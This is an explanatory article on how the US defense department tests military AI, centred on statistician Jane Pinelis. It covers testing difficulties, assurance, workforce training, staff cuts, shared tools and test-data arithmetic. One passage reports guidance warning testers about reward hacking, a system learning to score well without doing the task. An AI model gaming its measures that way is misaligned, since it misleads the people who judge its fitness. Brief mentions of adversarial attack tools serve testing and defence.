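# Jane Pinelis on building the workforce and infrastructure to test military AI

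## Why Pinelis treats AI testing as a capability to be funded

Jane Pinelis is a statistician who has led the testing of artificial intelligence at several US defense organizations. Test and evaluation, the field she comes from, means measuring how a system performs and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. Pinelis holds that the Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025) has to build and pay for the means of testing AI, as it would for any other military capability, because adding a check at the end of development is not enough.

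Pinelis earned a doctorate in statistics at the University of Michigan and then worked mostly on testing equipment under realistic conditions. She led the design and analysis of a much-publicized Marine Corps study of women in combat roles, according to a biography from CSIS, a Washington research institute. She later became the first test director of Project Maven, the Pentagon program that applies computer vision to drone footage. In January 2020 she joined the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) as its first chief of test and evaluation, according to *Jane Pinelis Promoted to JAIC Chief of AI Assurance* (Edwards, 2024). She was promoted there to chief of AI assurance, and held the same post at the Chief Digital and AI Office after it absorbed the center in 2022. She has since moved to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university laboratory with a long-term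 role in defense research.

### What makes AI hard to test

Military testers distinguish developmental from operational testing. Developmental testing measures components and systems against technical requirements while engineers are still building them. In operational testing, the intended users try a realistic system in a realistic setting and mission. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit for Congress, explains that contractors and government share the developmental work, but only the government does operational testing, normally before full-rate production. For a model that finds vehicles in drone video, a developmental test might run it on thousands of labeled images. An operational test would give it to an analyst on shift, with a poor data link and an enemy who hides his trucks.

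This sequence suits equipment that stays the same for a while. John Shanahan, the Joint AI Center's first director, has pointed out that older military software was upgraded in blocks every couple of years, which left time for each stage of testing. AI updates come more often, he told an audience, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

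In *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, an October briefing to systems engineers, Pinelis (2021) named three difficulties besides frequent updates.

Success is hard to define for military AI because its tasks are loosely bounded and keep changing, yet its failures can be catastrophic. A missile can be scored on whether it hits its target, but a tool that recommends which video feed an analyst should watch can't be scored until someone decides how many false alarms are as bad as one missed rocket launcher, which depends on the mission.

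Testers can also test only a fraction of the conditions in which a system will operate. If ten factors, such as weather, terrain and camera angle, have five settings each, there are 9,765,625 combinations.

Finally, results from the tested fraction are a poor guide to the rest. Pinelis called generalizing from them "difficult to impossible". A gun that shoots accurately at 10 and at 30 degrees will very probably do so at 20, and testers have long relied on such regularity to limit the number of trials. A neural network, which learns from examples, can fail in conditions that lie between two others where it works. Jon Elliott, who followed Pinelis as test chief, reused the slide ten months later in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), but wrote only "difficult".

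Pinelis concluded from this that testers should run smaller, more frequent trials, which she called tactical testing, each stressing one aspect of the mission, and build up from these to the formal operational test. She also concluded that systems need to fail gracefully, so that an error does limited harm, because any set of trials will miss some failures.

### Assurance and justified confidence

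Pinelis's job widened when she moved from chief of testing to chief of AI assurance. AI assurance means giving each party justified confidence that an AI-enabled system meets requirements and supports the mission ethically. Pinelis prefers "justified confidence" to "trust" because people can trust a machine for bad reasons. Justified confidence rests on evidence, and it can be measured and calibrated so that users rely on the system more where it performs well and less where it performs badly.

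In Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defense batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, blame a way of operating that had conditioned crews to accept whatever the system showed them. Too little trust is also a problem, since a crew that distrusts a good system will leave it switched off. Pinelis listed both over-trust and under-trust among the things testers should look for when they study people and machines together.

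At a 2022 symposium, Pinelis described assurance as supplying arguments and evidence that a system can meet warfighters' requirements in an operational environment. She said that no system will be perfect, but it must be "an asset and not a liability" (GovCIO Media, *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support*, 2022). The evidence is mostly test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them to a claim about use, for instance that the test images resemble the country where the drones will fly.

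The evidence that testing must provide can also depend on who needs confidence in the system. Elliott's list of stakeholders, drawn up while Pinelis ran the assurance directorate, includes warfighters, commanders, acquisition staff, regulators, taxpayers and allies. A single test report can't meet all their needs. Suppose that a vehicle-finding model is right 95% of the time by day and 50% by night, and that one test image in nine shows a night scene. Its overall score is 90%, which is enough for an acquisition official to accept it against a contract threshold of 90%. A soldier on a night patrol needs to know the 50% figure and have some idea of how the model behaves when it is wrong. An allied government deciding whether to let the system operate beside its own forces will ask whether the two sides' equipment can exchange data, and whether the system's use respects legal and ethical limits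 that the ally shares. It may have to decide without seeing classified test data.

This evidence also goes out of date because, as Elliott explained, developers keep updating the software, field data drift away from the training data, and adversaries adapt to the system's weaknesses. Any of these changes can undermine the case for applying an old test result to current use. Somebody has to monitor the fielded system for such changes and test it again when they occur. A team that disbands at delivery cannot do this, and a budget for one test campaign does not cover it. In 2022 the office had only just added testing after deployment to its portfolio, and was still asking how to instrument fielded systems and when to intervene.

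Pinelis's team had a heavy workload even before that. In May 2020, JAIC said the team was responsible for algorithm, system and operational testing of every AI product the center made. Pinelis was still trying to recruit more testers at the time.

### The program of work

Pinelis sorted the department's work into research, frameworks and resources. Research meant new methods for measuring, modeling and analyzing test results. One line of research was sequential test design, in which testers choose the next trial based on the results so far, which helps when they can run only a few of ten million combinations. Others dealt with systems that keep learning, with explaining a model's outputs, and with red-teaming, where testers play the adversary and try to make the system fail.

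The frameworks were written guidance for professional testers who do not know AI. Pinelis wanted them to let a non-expert write a reasonable first draft of a test plan. A later CDAO presentation, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), put the aim at roughly an 80 to 90% solution. One framework covered the fit between human and system, and followed an operator through observing, deciding and acting. Another covered integration, meaning whether the assembled system does its job reliably and securely and works with the systems around it.

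Resources were the physical and digital infrastructure, such as ranges, test beds, data storage and automated analysis. They included a test harness (software that scores models on held-back data in a repeatable way) and a standing purchase agreement through which offices could order testing from industry.

The Joint AI Center was also drawing up a roadmap with the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office), which oversees operational testing of major US military systems. It covered AI and autonomy together and had seven points:

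1. Make testing part of a capability's whole life, from first concept to retirement.
2. Improve existing test methods and develop new ones.
3. Invest in infrastructure, data tools and other solutions that programs can share.
4. Set up department-wide processes and common architectures.
5. Build a workforce that is competent in both AI and testing.
6. Establish long-term collaborations with the rest of government, industry, academia and allies.
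7. Apply all this to unsolved problems, among them responsible AI, cyber testing and simulation.

Most of these points require standing capacity that no single weapons program has much reason to buy. A program manager who pays for a shared data store or trains testers for the whole department spends money on other people's projects. That is the best argument for central funding, although the briefing gave no costs, dates or responsible offices for the items on the list. Pinelis did give a rough overall timeline, which placed one-off solutions five years in the past, general research with concrete frameworks two years in the past, and scaling up across the department two years ahead, in 2023. Elliott showed the same timeline in August 2022, with scaling up still two years away.

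### Fast enough and better

Pinelis opened the 2021 briefing by claiming that testing is an opportunity for "asymmetric advantage" in AI, and that the department does not have to be the fastest if it develops "fast enough and better".

The slides contain little evidence that testing provides an asymmetric advantage. Such an advantage requires a rival who tests less well, and Pinelis offered no comparison with any other country. She also gave no figure for "fast enough". Her own account of the difficulties weakens the claim, because a department that can barely generalize from its tests will often be unable to tell which of two systems is better. She also headed an office that stood to gain from a larger test budget.

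A more modest version of the argument, which requires no assumption about what rivals do, holds up better. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that models that do well on synthetic tests may do worse inside real command systems, and that without military benchmarks the billions going into new models will bring diminishing returns. At least one test has also produced information commanders could use. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts.

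The usual objection to testing is that it causes delays. Pinelis acknowledged this objection in October 2020, when she described a fear inside the Department of Defense that testing could become a "bottleneck" for AI. Her remark appears in *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively on AI*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reprinted from the news site FedScoop.

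The occasion was a panel on *Building Trust Through Testing*, a report that Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz had published the day before through the consultancy WestExec Advisors. Flournoy had been the Pentagon's policy chief and Haines a deputy national security adviser. They answered the objection by arguing that robust testing increases trust and so, in CSET's summary, accelerates deployment. They wanted a coordinating body under the Secretary of Defense's office, a testing framework scaled to risk, and joint research with industry and academia, according to CSET's *Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz Defense Department must modernize to support artificial intelligence*. They also asked Congress for new budget authority to buy test tools and studies. Flournoy acknowledged the worry about speed, warning on the panel that a department that failed to balance thorough testing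 with quick fielding could lose its technical edge.

Pinelis and the three authors agreed on a great deal, but their agreement is weak corroboration because officials of the Joint AI Center had given interviews for the report. As part of its work on the future of AI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had recommended a $540,000 contract to produce and distribute the report.

The record on delay partly supports both sides. Weapons programs often blame delays on problems found in testing, and in June 2025 GAO estimated that 79 major programs would take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. But GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes the optimistic assumptions that programs start from. In its view, the schedule slips because the system has defects. GAO also concedes that traditional, reactive testing does little to speed up development. It recommends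 that the department involve testers early and follow leading companies, whose developers test in repeated cycles and hear from users throughout. Pinelis told a conference covered in AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E* that early testing lets crews fix a mistake before they build on top of it.

Recent policy has gone the other way. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense cut the operational test office's staff roughly in half. A January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and called for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release. The department then missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry point to other causes of delay, including security authorizations that can take 12 to 18 months and a shortage of engineers. One missed deadline proves little, but it suggests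 that performance testing was not the only obstacle.

The claim that trusted systems reach the field sooner also has a weakness, because a system can be widely used without current evidence that it works. Kane and Chaudhry repeat the claim, writing that operators bypass systems they do not trust. Yet they also describe how US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, while nobody could say how many of Maven's identifications were correct. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) treats adoption by operators as arguably the only measure of trust that matters, and warns that demanding technical assurance could mean spending money on systems that never fully reach the field. Maven passed by that measure but not by Pinelis's, because the confidence in it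 was not based on a current test.

Neither side has compared AI programs that were tested early with similar ones that were hardly tested, to see which reached users sooner and worked once there. Until someone does, Pinelis's argument that early testing gets systems to users faster is weaker than her argument that commanders will use these systems anyway and can learn only from testing when to stop trusting the output. If tests then back up, the department can waive them or hire more people to run them.

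## Finding and training people who can test AI

Hiring more people is difficult because AI testing takes two kinds of knowledge that the Department of Defense is short of. According to the Joint AI Center, Pinelis was working with its personnel staff in May 2020 to recruit "more qualified and diversely-talented AI and test professionals". Her team also wanted operations and systems analysts, who work out how a piece of equipment affects the mission and the systems around it.

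Two years later, in June 2022, people who could test AI were still hard to find. Jon Elliott, by then test chief at the Chief Digital and AI Office, told a Pentagon symposium that the department had always had too few testers, that AI expertise was scarce too, and that industry wanted the same people. Harper reports in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* that Elliott saw two ways to get people with both skills. The department could hire AI specialists and teach them how the military tests, or it could take testers from its ranges and teach them how AI works, including the mathematics of neural networks.

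### Two kinds of trainee

AI specialists already know how to train a model and score it on held-back data, but they have to learn to build a trial around a military mission, with ordinary soldiers at the controls and someone playing the enemy. Their likely mistake is to judge a system by the model's score alone. A model can find 95% of the trucks in a set of images and still be useless to an analyst who gets its alerts a minute late. Specialists from industry may also keep improving the model during the trial, as they would at a software company, so the results apply to a version that nobody will field.

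Range testers know all this, but some of their methods depend on assumptions that don't hold for AI. For example, they establish a truck's reliability by driving it 5,000 miles around a track, which Elliott said does not work for an autonomous vehicle.

The truck test assumes that breakdowns occur at a steady average rate. If they do, testers can be 95% confident that a truck that covers 5,000 miles without a breakdown will average at least 1,670 miles between breakdowns (5,000 divided by about 3). Parts wear in much the same way on the track as on other roads, so the result is evidence about how the truck will perform elsewhere. An autonomous vehicle can also fail because its software misreads a scene, such as a flooded road or a fallen power line. After a few laps the track offers hardly any new scenes, so the remaining miles add little evidence about other roads. The old formula would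 still give 1,670 miles with 95% confidence, but that figure would be almost meaningless as a measure of the vehicle's reliability on those roads.

How much machine learning a range tester needs to know depends on the system. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, judged in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) that today's test processes are generally adequate for software that recognizes major combat equipment, because such equipment and the sensors that observe it change slowly. For roadside bombs, where an enemy may adapt within days or hours, the board wanted automated tests with a human reviewing the overall results. Its hardest case was an electronic warfare system that learns during the fight, too fast for any human to check each change. Testers of such a system have to examine in advance the guardrails that limit what it can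 take in and do, and a short course will not prepare them for that work.

Nobody appears to have compared the results of hiring AI specialists with those of retraining existing testers. Retraining looks easier to scale, since the Department of Defense already employs nearly 10,000 people in test and evaluation, according to its *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025). The department has limited means to outbid industry for specialists. Its fund for hard-to-fill civilian jobs has typically provided about $10 million for recruitment, retention and relocation, and about another $10 million for repaying student loans, but testers share that money with other occupations. The department can also pay more for a few exceptional experts. It probably makes sense to hire a small core of AI specialists for the hardest systems and retrain range testers for the rest.

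### Frameworks for people who are not experts

Pinelis's third answer to the shortage was to reduce how much each tester needs to know by supplying the frameworks in her 2021 briefing. Her center worked on them with several research bodies, including Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories on how well people and systems work together.

By 2024 her old office had turned the idea into a program for working-level testers. CDAO planned to teach them the basic concepts, explain the available test techniques, and give them code and guides for common tasks. It also wanted to write good practice into policy. That would help testers who don't know AI negotiate with developers who do, because the testers could point to a rule.

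The office did not define how to measure the 80 to 90% solution it wanted these testers to reach. That goal is also more ambitious than the "reasonable first passes" Pinelis had described, which implied that somebody else would finish the plan. The office had good reason to want such help for testers. In the same presentation, it named their lack of maturity and domain knowledge as one of three key problems in AI testing.

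The missing 10 to 20% probably includes some of the most important parts of the plan. A framework is best at covering what many programs have in common, so it leaves out what is specific to one mission or dataset. The office's lessons from supporting AI programs give an idea of what a non-expert would miss.

The office warned testers that they would "almost certainly" get the split between training data and test data wrong the first time. Suppose a tester has 10,000 frames of drone video and holds back a random 20% for testing. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so almost every test frame has a near-duplicate in the training set. The model can then score well by remembering the training frames, so a high score is weak evidence that it will do well over a new town. Holding back whole flights or whole regions avoids the problem. A specialist would do this without being told, but a newcomer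 may not see anything wrong with the random split.

Testers also can't easily use a template to choose measures of success. The office told them to expect their first metrics to be wrong and to keep revising them. It also said that AI makes it harder to decide how much testing is enough, and that generative AI makes it more important to test the human and the machine together. It warned of reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing the task. A tester who doesn't know about this problem could mistake the high score for success.

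The frameworks can't replace experts, but they can still help a small number of experts cover more programs if an expert finishes each plan. If a plan takes an expert ten days and a non-expert can do 80% of it, one expert could in principle serve five programs in the time it now takes to serve one. In practice, the last 20% may take more than two days, because it contains the hard questions and the expert also has to check the rest.

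### What the department teaches

The Defense Science Board found in August 2024 that the test workforce would struggle to keep up with new technology, and that the Defense Department had trouble hiring and keeping testers. The people who operate and maintain the major test ranges could not earn testing credentials because the department did not count them as part of its acquisition workforce. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains people who buy and test equipment for the department, was still developing a course on testing AI, and limited funding slowed its work on emerging technologies. The board recommended using courses from research universities in the meantime, and giving testers temporary postings in program offices and industry.

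A year later, the Department of Defense's standard training for testers still contained little on AI. The eight certification courses it listed in August 2025 take 173 hours in total and cover acquisition, systems engineering and general test practice. None of their descriptions mentions AI. Testers are supposed to get specialist knowledge from credentials, which are sets of courses that end in a project or an exam. The department named AI testing as an example of what credentials would cover, but it had fully released only one of 17 testing credentials, a 32-hour one in statistical test design. Of the rest, ten were in planning, one in design and five in development.

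Training for that credential is useful for AI testers because they learn to calculate sample sizes and state the uncertainty of a result. They also learn fractional factorial designs, in which they test a chosen fraction of all combinations of conditions and estimate the rest from a statistical model. These designs usually assume complicated interactions between conditions are small. That assumption is often unsafe for a neural network, and a tester who learned only the method could be overconfident in applying it.

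The department also sets out competencies, the knowledge and skills a tester needs. It can write a separate set for each specialty within a field, but it has not divided testing into specialties, so this system has no separate set for AI testers. The department left a thorough analysis of skill gaps for future consideration. Without one, it can't say how many of its nearly 10,000 testers can test AI.

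In a separate personnel system, the Department of Defense does recognize the job. It defines an "AI Test & Evaluation Specialist" as someone who tests whether AI is and remains robust, secure and trustworthy, and who reports concerns to leadership. Slides from a conference held by AFCEA (2026), a defense technology association, still listed the role in April 2026, with the Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for it. Managers can use the label to find out where AI testers work and direct training to them, but the training itself has to be provided separately.

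### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

While these courses were being prepared, the Department of Defense cut the staff who check its operational tests. In a May 27, 2025 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days.

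The size of the cut depends on which count is used. A defense official said the office had 94 people before the cut, including 82 civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. GAO counted 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO also reported that the number of authorized civilian positions had risen again, to 45, by January 2026.

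Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the change would return the office to its legal role of oversight and show more trust in the military services, which conduct the tests themselves. Hegseth estimated that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Most of that must come from contractors and other spending, since cutting 96 civilian positions would otherwise have to save over $3 million per position. Members of Congress complained in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) that the department had still not supplied any analysis to justify the cut.

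Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, criticized the cut on a conference panel with Pinelis, AFCEA reported. Cummings called it reckless to put generative AI inside weapons, especially after the government had shrunk the organization that could evaluate them. Unless the department regained some of that capability, she said, "warfighters are going to die". She recalled that 36 fighter pilots had died in three years of her Navy service, all because of problems that testing could have caught. Pinelis called for the government to enforce testing policies for AI.

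The services kept their own testers, so Cummings went too far in suggesting that no part of the government could now evaluate such a weapon. The 36 deaths she cited support testing in general, but they don't show how many lives a central oversight office would have saved. Former officials took a milder view in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), saying the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer.

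The best evidence so far supports the concern about second opinions. GAO found in June 2026 that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and were overseeing programs outside their expertise. This finding rests largely on what the staff told the auditors, and the staff have an interest in a bigger office. They reported a particular gap in electronic warfare, the field where the Defense Science Board found its hardest example of AI to test. The department also closed the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but new cyber and space units recovered faster than most of the office. The auditors did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of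 the cut.

A weaker second review of test plans matters more for AI than for a truck. If a service tester without AI expertise writes 80 or 90% of a sound plan, someone else has to notice what is missing, and a reviewer at the operational test office was one of the people who might have. Outsiders can also check less than before because the office has taken its annual reports off its public website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Congress has required the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

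### How a manager can recognize a competent test team

Because there is no finished AI credential yet, a manager has to judge a team by its work. A good team will ask what the system is for before it proposes a metric, and will ask how the consequences of a false alarm compare with those of a miss. Its plan should include a date for revising the metrics after users have tried the system.

The team should be able to explain where its test data came from, how it kept that data separate from the training data, and how often developers have seen results on the test data. The team should also keep unused data in reserve, as CDAO advises.

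A test team's reports should state how uncertain the results are and where they do not apply. Suppose a model finds 95 of 100 trucks. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 89 to 98%. If only ten of those trucks appeared at night and the model found five, the interval for night use runs from about 24 to 76%. A competent team reports the night interval without being asked, not just the overall 95% success rate, and requests more night footage.

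A manager can also check whether the team has tried to fool the model and watched soldiers use it, since testing should include both. The Department of Defense's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* task list includes attacking AI tools in operationally realistic environments and reporting deficiencies along with possible solutions. GAO wants testers involved early, and a team that first sees a system when it is finished can do little more than assess it.

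The most direct check is a practical exam. The manager gives the team a model and a dataset with known faults, without telling the team what they are. The faults might include images that appear in both the training and test sets, a batch of wrong labels, and a type of terrain on which the model fails. The manager will learn more from how many faults the team finds and how it explains them than from a certificate for a course that doesn't cover AI.

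## Building shared test tools, data and ranges

Even a competent test team needs equipment, software and data. In her 2021 briefing, Pinelis listed these as instrumentation, ranges, test beds, data infrastructure and automated analyses.

### What each resource does

Instrumentation records what happened in a trial. Testers call this record ground truth. If a drone is looking for trucks, position trackers on the drone and on each truck let testers work out afterward which trucks were in view when the model reported nothing. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a review of needs for fiscal 2025, the operational test office (DOT&E) asked for tools that collect time and position data consistently on every range.

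Ranges are areas of land, sea and air where the military can safely fly, shoot and jam radio signals. A test bed is a smaller, controlled setup that joins real parts to simulated surroundings, for instance by feeding artificial video to a drone's own computer. Testers can use it to repeat rare or dangerous situations as often as they like. DOT&E wants more of both for unmanned systems, including ranges where several systems can operate together and a "credible synthetic range" that accepts real hardware and software.

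Data infrastructure stores the recordings, the correct labels and the results so that another team can find and reuse them. Automated analysis scores new software without anyone reviewing the footage by hand. Pinelis's center was working on test data with Virginia Tech and the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees investment in test ranges. About four years later, DOT&E was still calling for robust data infrastructure.

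### The first test harness

By May 2020, Pinelis's team had bought a test harness for the Joint AI Center's logistics project. It ran on the Joint Common Foundation, the center's shared platform for developing AI. The team used the harness to score vendors' models on representative test data and recommended which ones to field, according to the center.

A harness makes vendors' scores comparable by testing every model on the same data and applying the same counting rules. Without one, a vendor might count a truck as found if the model's box covers half of it, while another requires three quarters. If both report a 90% detection rate, a buyer can't tell from those figures which model is better.

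The logistics project also let the team practice uploading, storing and updating test software on a shared platform. JAIC planned to extend the harness to its other projects and eventually to testers across the department. By October 2021, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Air Force and Army research laboratories and the Test Resource Management Center were also working on the harness. Pinelis wanted the Joint Common Foundation to be a testing hub that any part of the department could use, but her slides did not include the number of users or a date for opening the harness to everyone.

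### JATIC and RAVEN

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) took up the same idea in the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program of shared software for testing AI models. A survey of demand found widespread interest in department-wide test infrastructure. CDAO reported in its 2024 presentation that programs were already paying for their own test resources but still wanted central support. This is only modest evidence that they would use what the office built, since programs have little reason to turn down help funded from another budget.

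The office named two problems for JATIC to solve besides testers' lack of AI knowledge. Tools were hard to scale across the department's many computing environments, platforms and missions, and testers lacked tools for operationally realistic conditions.

JATIC covers only model testing, which needs data and a computer but no aircraft, crew or enemy. CDAO chose this stage because the same tools can serve many missions, while later stages require knowledge of a particular field. JATIC began with image classification, in which a model gives a whole picture one label, and object detection, in which the model also marks where each object is. People can label the right answers to both tasks in advance, so software can score the model's answers. A chatbot that drafts an operations plan is much harder to score this way. The narrow scope made the program manageable but left much of the problem of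 testing under realistic conditions unsolved.

The software consists mainly of libraries, packages of ready-made code in the programming language Python. A tester could use them in roughly this order:

1. Terminus splits a dataset into training, validation and test sets while keeping subgroups fairly represented.
2. RealLabel compares a model's outputs with the labels to find images that people may have labeled wrongly.
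3. A dataset analysis library measures how similar two datasets are and whether new data have drifted away from old data.
4. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images in ways that imitate a real sensor, so that testers can see whether performance drops.
5. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attacks the model with inputs designed to fool it, and also contains defenses.
6. The XAI Toolkit produces maps of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.
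7. Gradient puts the results into a standard PowerPoint report.

The libraries use common formats for models, data and metrics, so a tester can replace one detector with another, or pass results from one tool to the next, without rewriting the code.

Some teams already train, store and release models on a commercial platform, such as Databricks or SageMaker, and can add the libraries to it. CDAO offered RAVEN to teams without one. RAVEN combines open-source tools for storing data, tracking model versions and experiments, displaying results and sharing graphics processors. Scripts install it on a commercial cloud, a team's own servers, a single machine or a supercomputer. RAVEN can also run a whole test plan automatically, which matters when developers retrain often. Its version records let a team check that an old score belongs to the model it is about to field.

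Pinelis's role in JATIC is unclear. She called for common infrastructure in 2021 and later led AI assurance at CDAO, which runs the program. But CDAO's presentation does not name her, and Elliott and Asif Mehmood wrote the *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program*. The evidence supports calling her an early advocate of such a program, but not its designer.

In mid-2026, CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still listed JATIC as a current program but gave no number of users. By then CDAO reported to the Pentagon's chief technology officer instead of the deputy secretary. Some analysts had warned that this change could bury its AI work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy chief, disagreed. He said in Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that the move had helped the office work faster and concentrate on delivery.

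### How much data a test needs

Test software is of little use without test data, and a simple calculation shows how much a program may need. The example is an illustration and does not come from Pinelis. Suppose that a model finds about 90% of vehicles, and testers want to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of labeled objects is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

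where p is the expected rate (0.9) and E is the margin of error (0.03). The answer is 384.2, so the testers need 385 objects.

That is enough for one set of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, two kinds of weather and two sensors make 20 combinations, and 385 objects for each come to 7,700. If the testers spread 385 objects over all 20, they would have about 19 per combination and a margin of error of more than 13 points for each. They could use less data by assuming that performance changes smoothly from one condition to another, but that assumption often fails for neural networks. The 7,700 objects measure only how often the model misses a vehicle. To measure false alarms, the testers also need scenes without vehicles.

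The formula assumes that the objects are independent, but frames from the same video are not. If a model misses a truck under a tree, it will probably miss the same truck in the next frame. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames from each pass over a truck and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 25.5. The 385 frames give about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 15.

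To get back to 3 points, the testers would need about 9,800 frames from 196 passes, or a single frame from each of 385 passes. Labeling 25 times as many frames would only cut the number of passes by about half, so variety in the flights matters more than the amount of footage. Artificially altered images have a similar limit. A hazy copy of a picture helps test the effect of haze, but it still shows the same truck in the same place.

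Test data also lose value when developers reuse them. If developers train a model on the test images it got wrong, its later scores on that test will be inflated. This can also happen if they only use the scores to choose between versions of a model. If 20 versions all have a true detection rate of 90%, each version's score on 385 objects will typically be off by about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 93% by luck, and the developers will probably pick that one. Versions of the same model tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

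A program that retrained its model four times a year and replaced all its test data each time would need 30,800 new objects a year. Five programs looking for the same vehicles would need 154,000 if each collected its own, but could share one set of 30,800. This is a strong reason to share the cost of data. The case for sharing the cost of software is weaker, since five of the 11 tools in CDAO's list were existing open-source products.

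Sharing a test set creates a risk, because five teams tuning their models to it will make its scores unreliable sooner than one team would. The host can slow this down by keeping the images hidden, running the models itself and limiting how often each team may submit a model.

### Central tools and local needs

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* in 2023 at the Air Force's request. It found that the service's AI projects had made up their own test procedures because there were no AI-specific standards. According to the study, such ad hoc methods are inconsistent and do not scale. The projects had mostly followed sound commercial practice, so their tests were not necessarily bad. But the Air Force had no service-wide infrastructure for testing AI-enabled autonomous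 systems, and a project starting from nothing has to pay again for what another has already built.

The committee wanted a general or senior civilian to take charge of AI testing, with the money and authority to change it across the service. At the time, nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force or the service chiefs had that authority. The Joint AI Center had also set up a community of AI testers, which the committee said had helped the field advance over the previous two years.

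The same study contains a good argument for keeping some testing local. The committee concluded that AI requires "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users than older systems do (National Academies chapter on future testing). This would be hard to provide from a distant test center. May Casterline, the committee's co-chair and a data scientist at Nvidia, told Federal News Network that commercial companies can send data from the field to a central cloud, but that military systems often operate where this is difficult. These systems also face strict security rules and tight limits on size, weight and power. A central test set may therefore lack conditions that units have recently encountered.

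John Shanahan suggested in April 2025 that specially qualified people in combat units could test some AI updates during a war. He was speaking at the launch of *Safe and Effective*, a report by Josh Wallin for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Wallin worried that the department would slow itself down by treating all AI alike, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said software for personnel records needs different tests and criteria than a weapon does.

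Wallin's objection applies to using a single test process for everything, but programs can share tools without sharing a process. For example, two programs can use the same code to count missed objects and still set different limits on how many misses they will accept.

Classified networks are a bigger practical obstacle. A harness on an unclassified cloud can't run tests on secret imagery, so each network needs its own copy and security approval. Somebody also has to pay to keep the copies aligned, because their results may stop being comparable if they're updated at different times.

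Separate efforts have continued in the meantime. The Air Force Test Center (AFTC) has its own data environment, which connects its computers to one another and to the cloud. In its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (January 2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency asked industry how to build an AI testing capability suited to intelligence work. These projects only partly duplicate central work, because each organization has data and networks that outsiders can't easily use.

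Programs should probably share scoring code, data formats and hidden test sets for common targets. Each program can then choose its own metrics, collect data on its own missions and run trials with its own users. CDAO's survey and the Air Force study both support sharing, although the CDAO presentation did not estimate the cost of the duplication that sharing would avoid.

### Pinelis's later call, and two new platforms

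Pinelis discussed infrastructure again on July 15, 2025, on the panel where Missy Cummings criticized the staff cuts, at a conference in Reston, Virginia, that AFCEA lists as *TechNet Emergence 2025*. AFCEA reported that, besides enforced testing policies, she called for early, frequent and repeatable tests, for live, virtual and constructive simulation, and for ways to store the resulting data. Her employer, the Applied Physics Laboratory, had a stake in the subject because it had helped to develop the test harness.

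In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated equipment, as in a flight simulator. In a constructive one, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment. Constructive simulations are cheap enough to run thousands of times, but they can leave out something important about the people.

Wallin gave an example at the CNAS launch. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA had developed a dogfighting program that beat a human pilot in a digital simulation. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard, pilots kept switching it off because of the novel maneuvers that had looked promising. A trial with pilots in a simulator might have revealed the problem before anyone flew.

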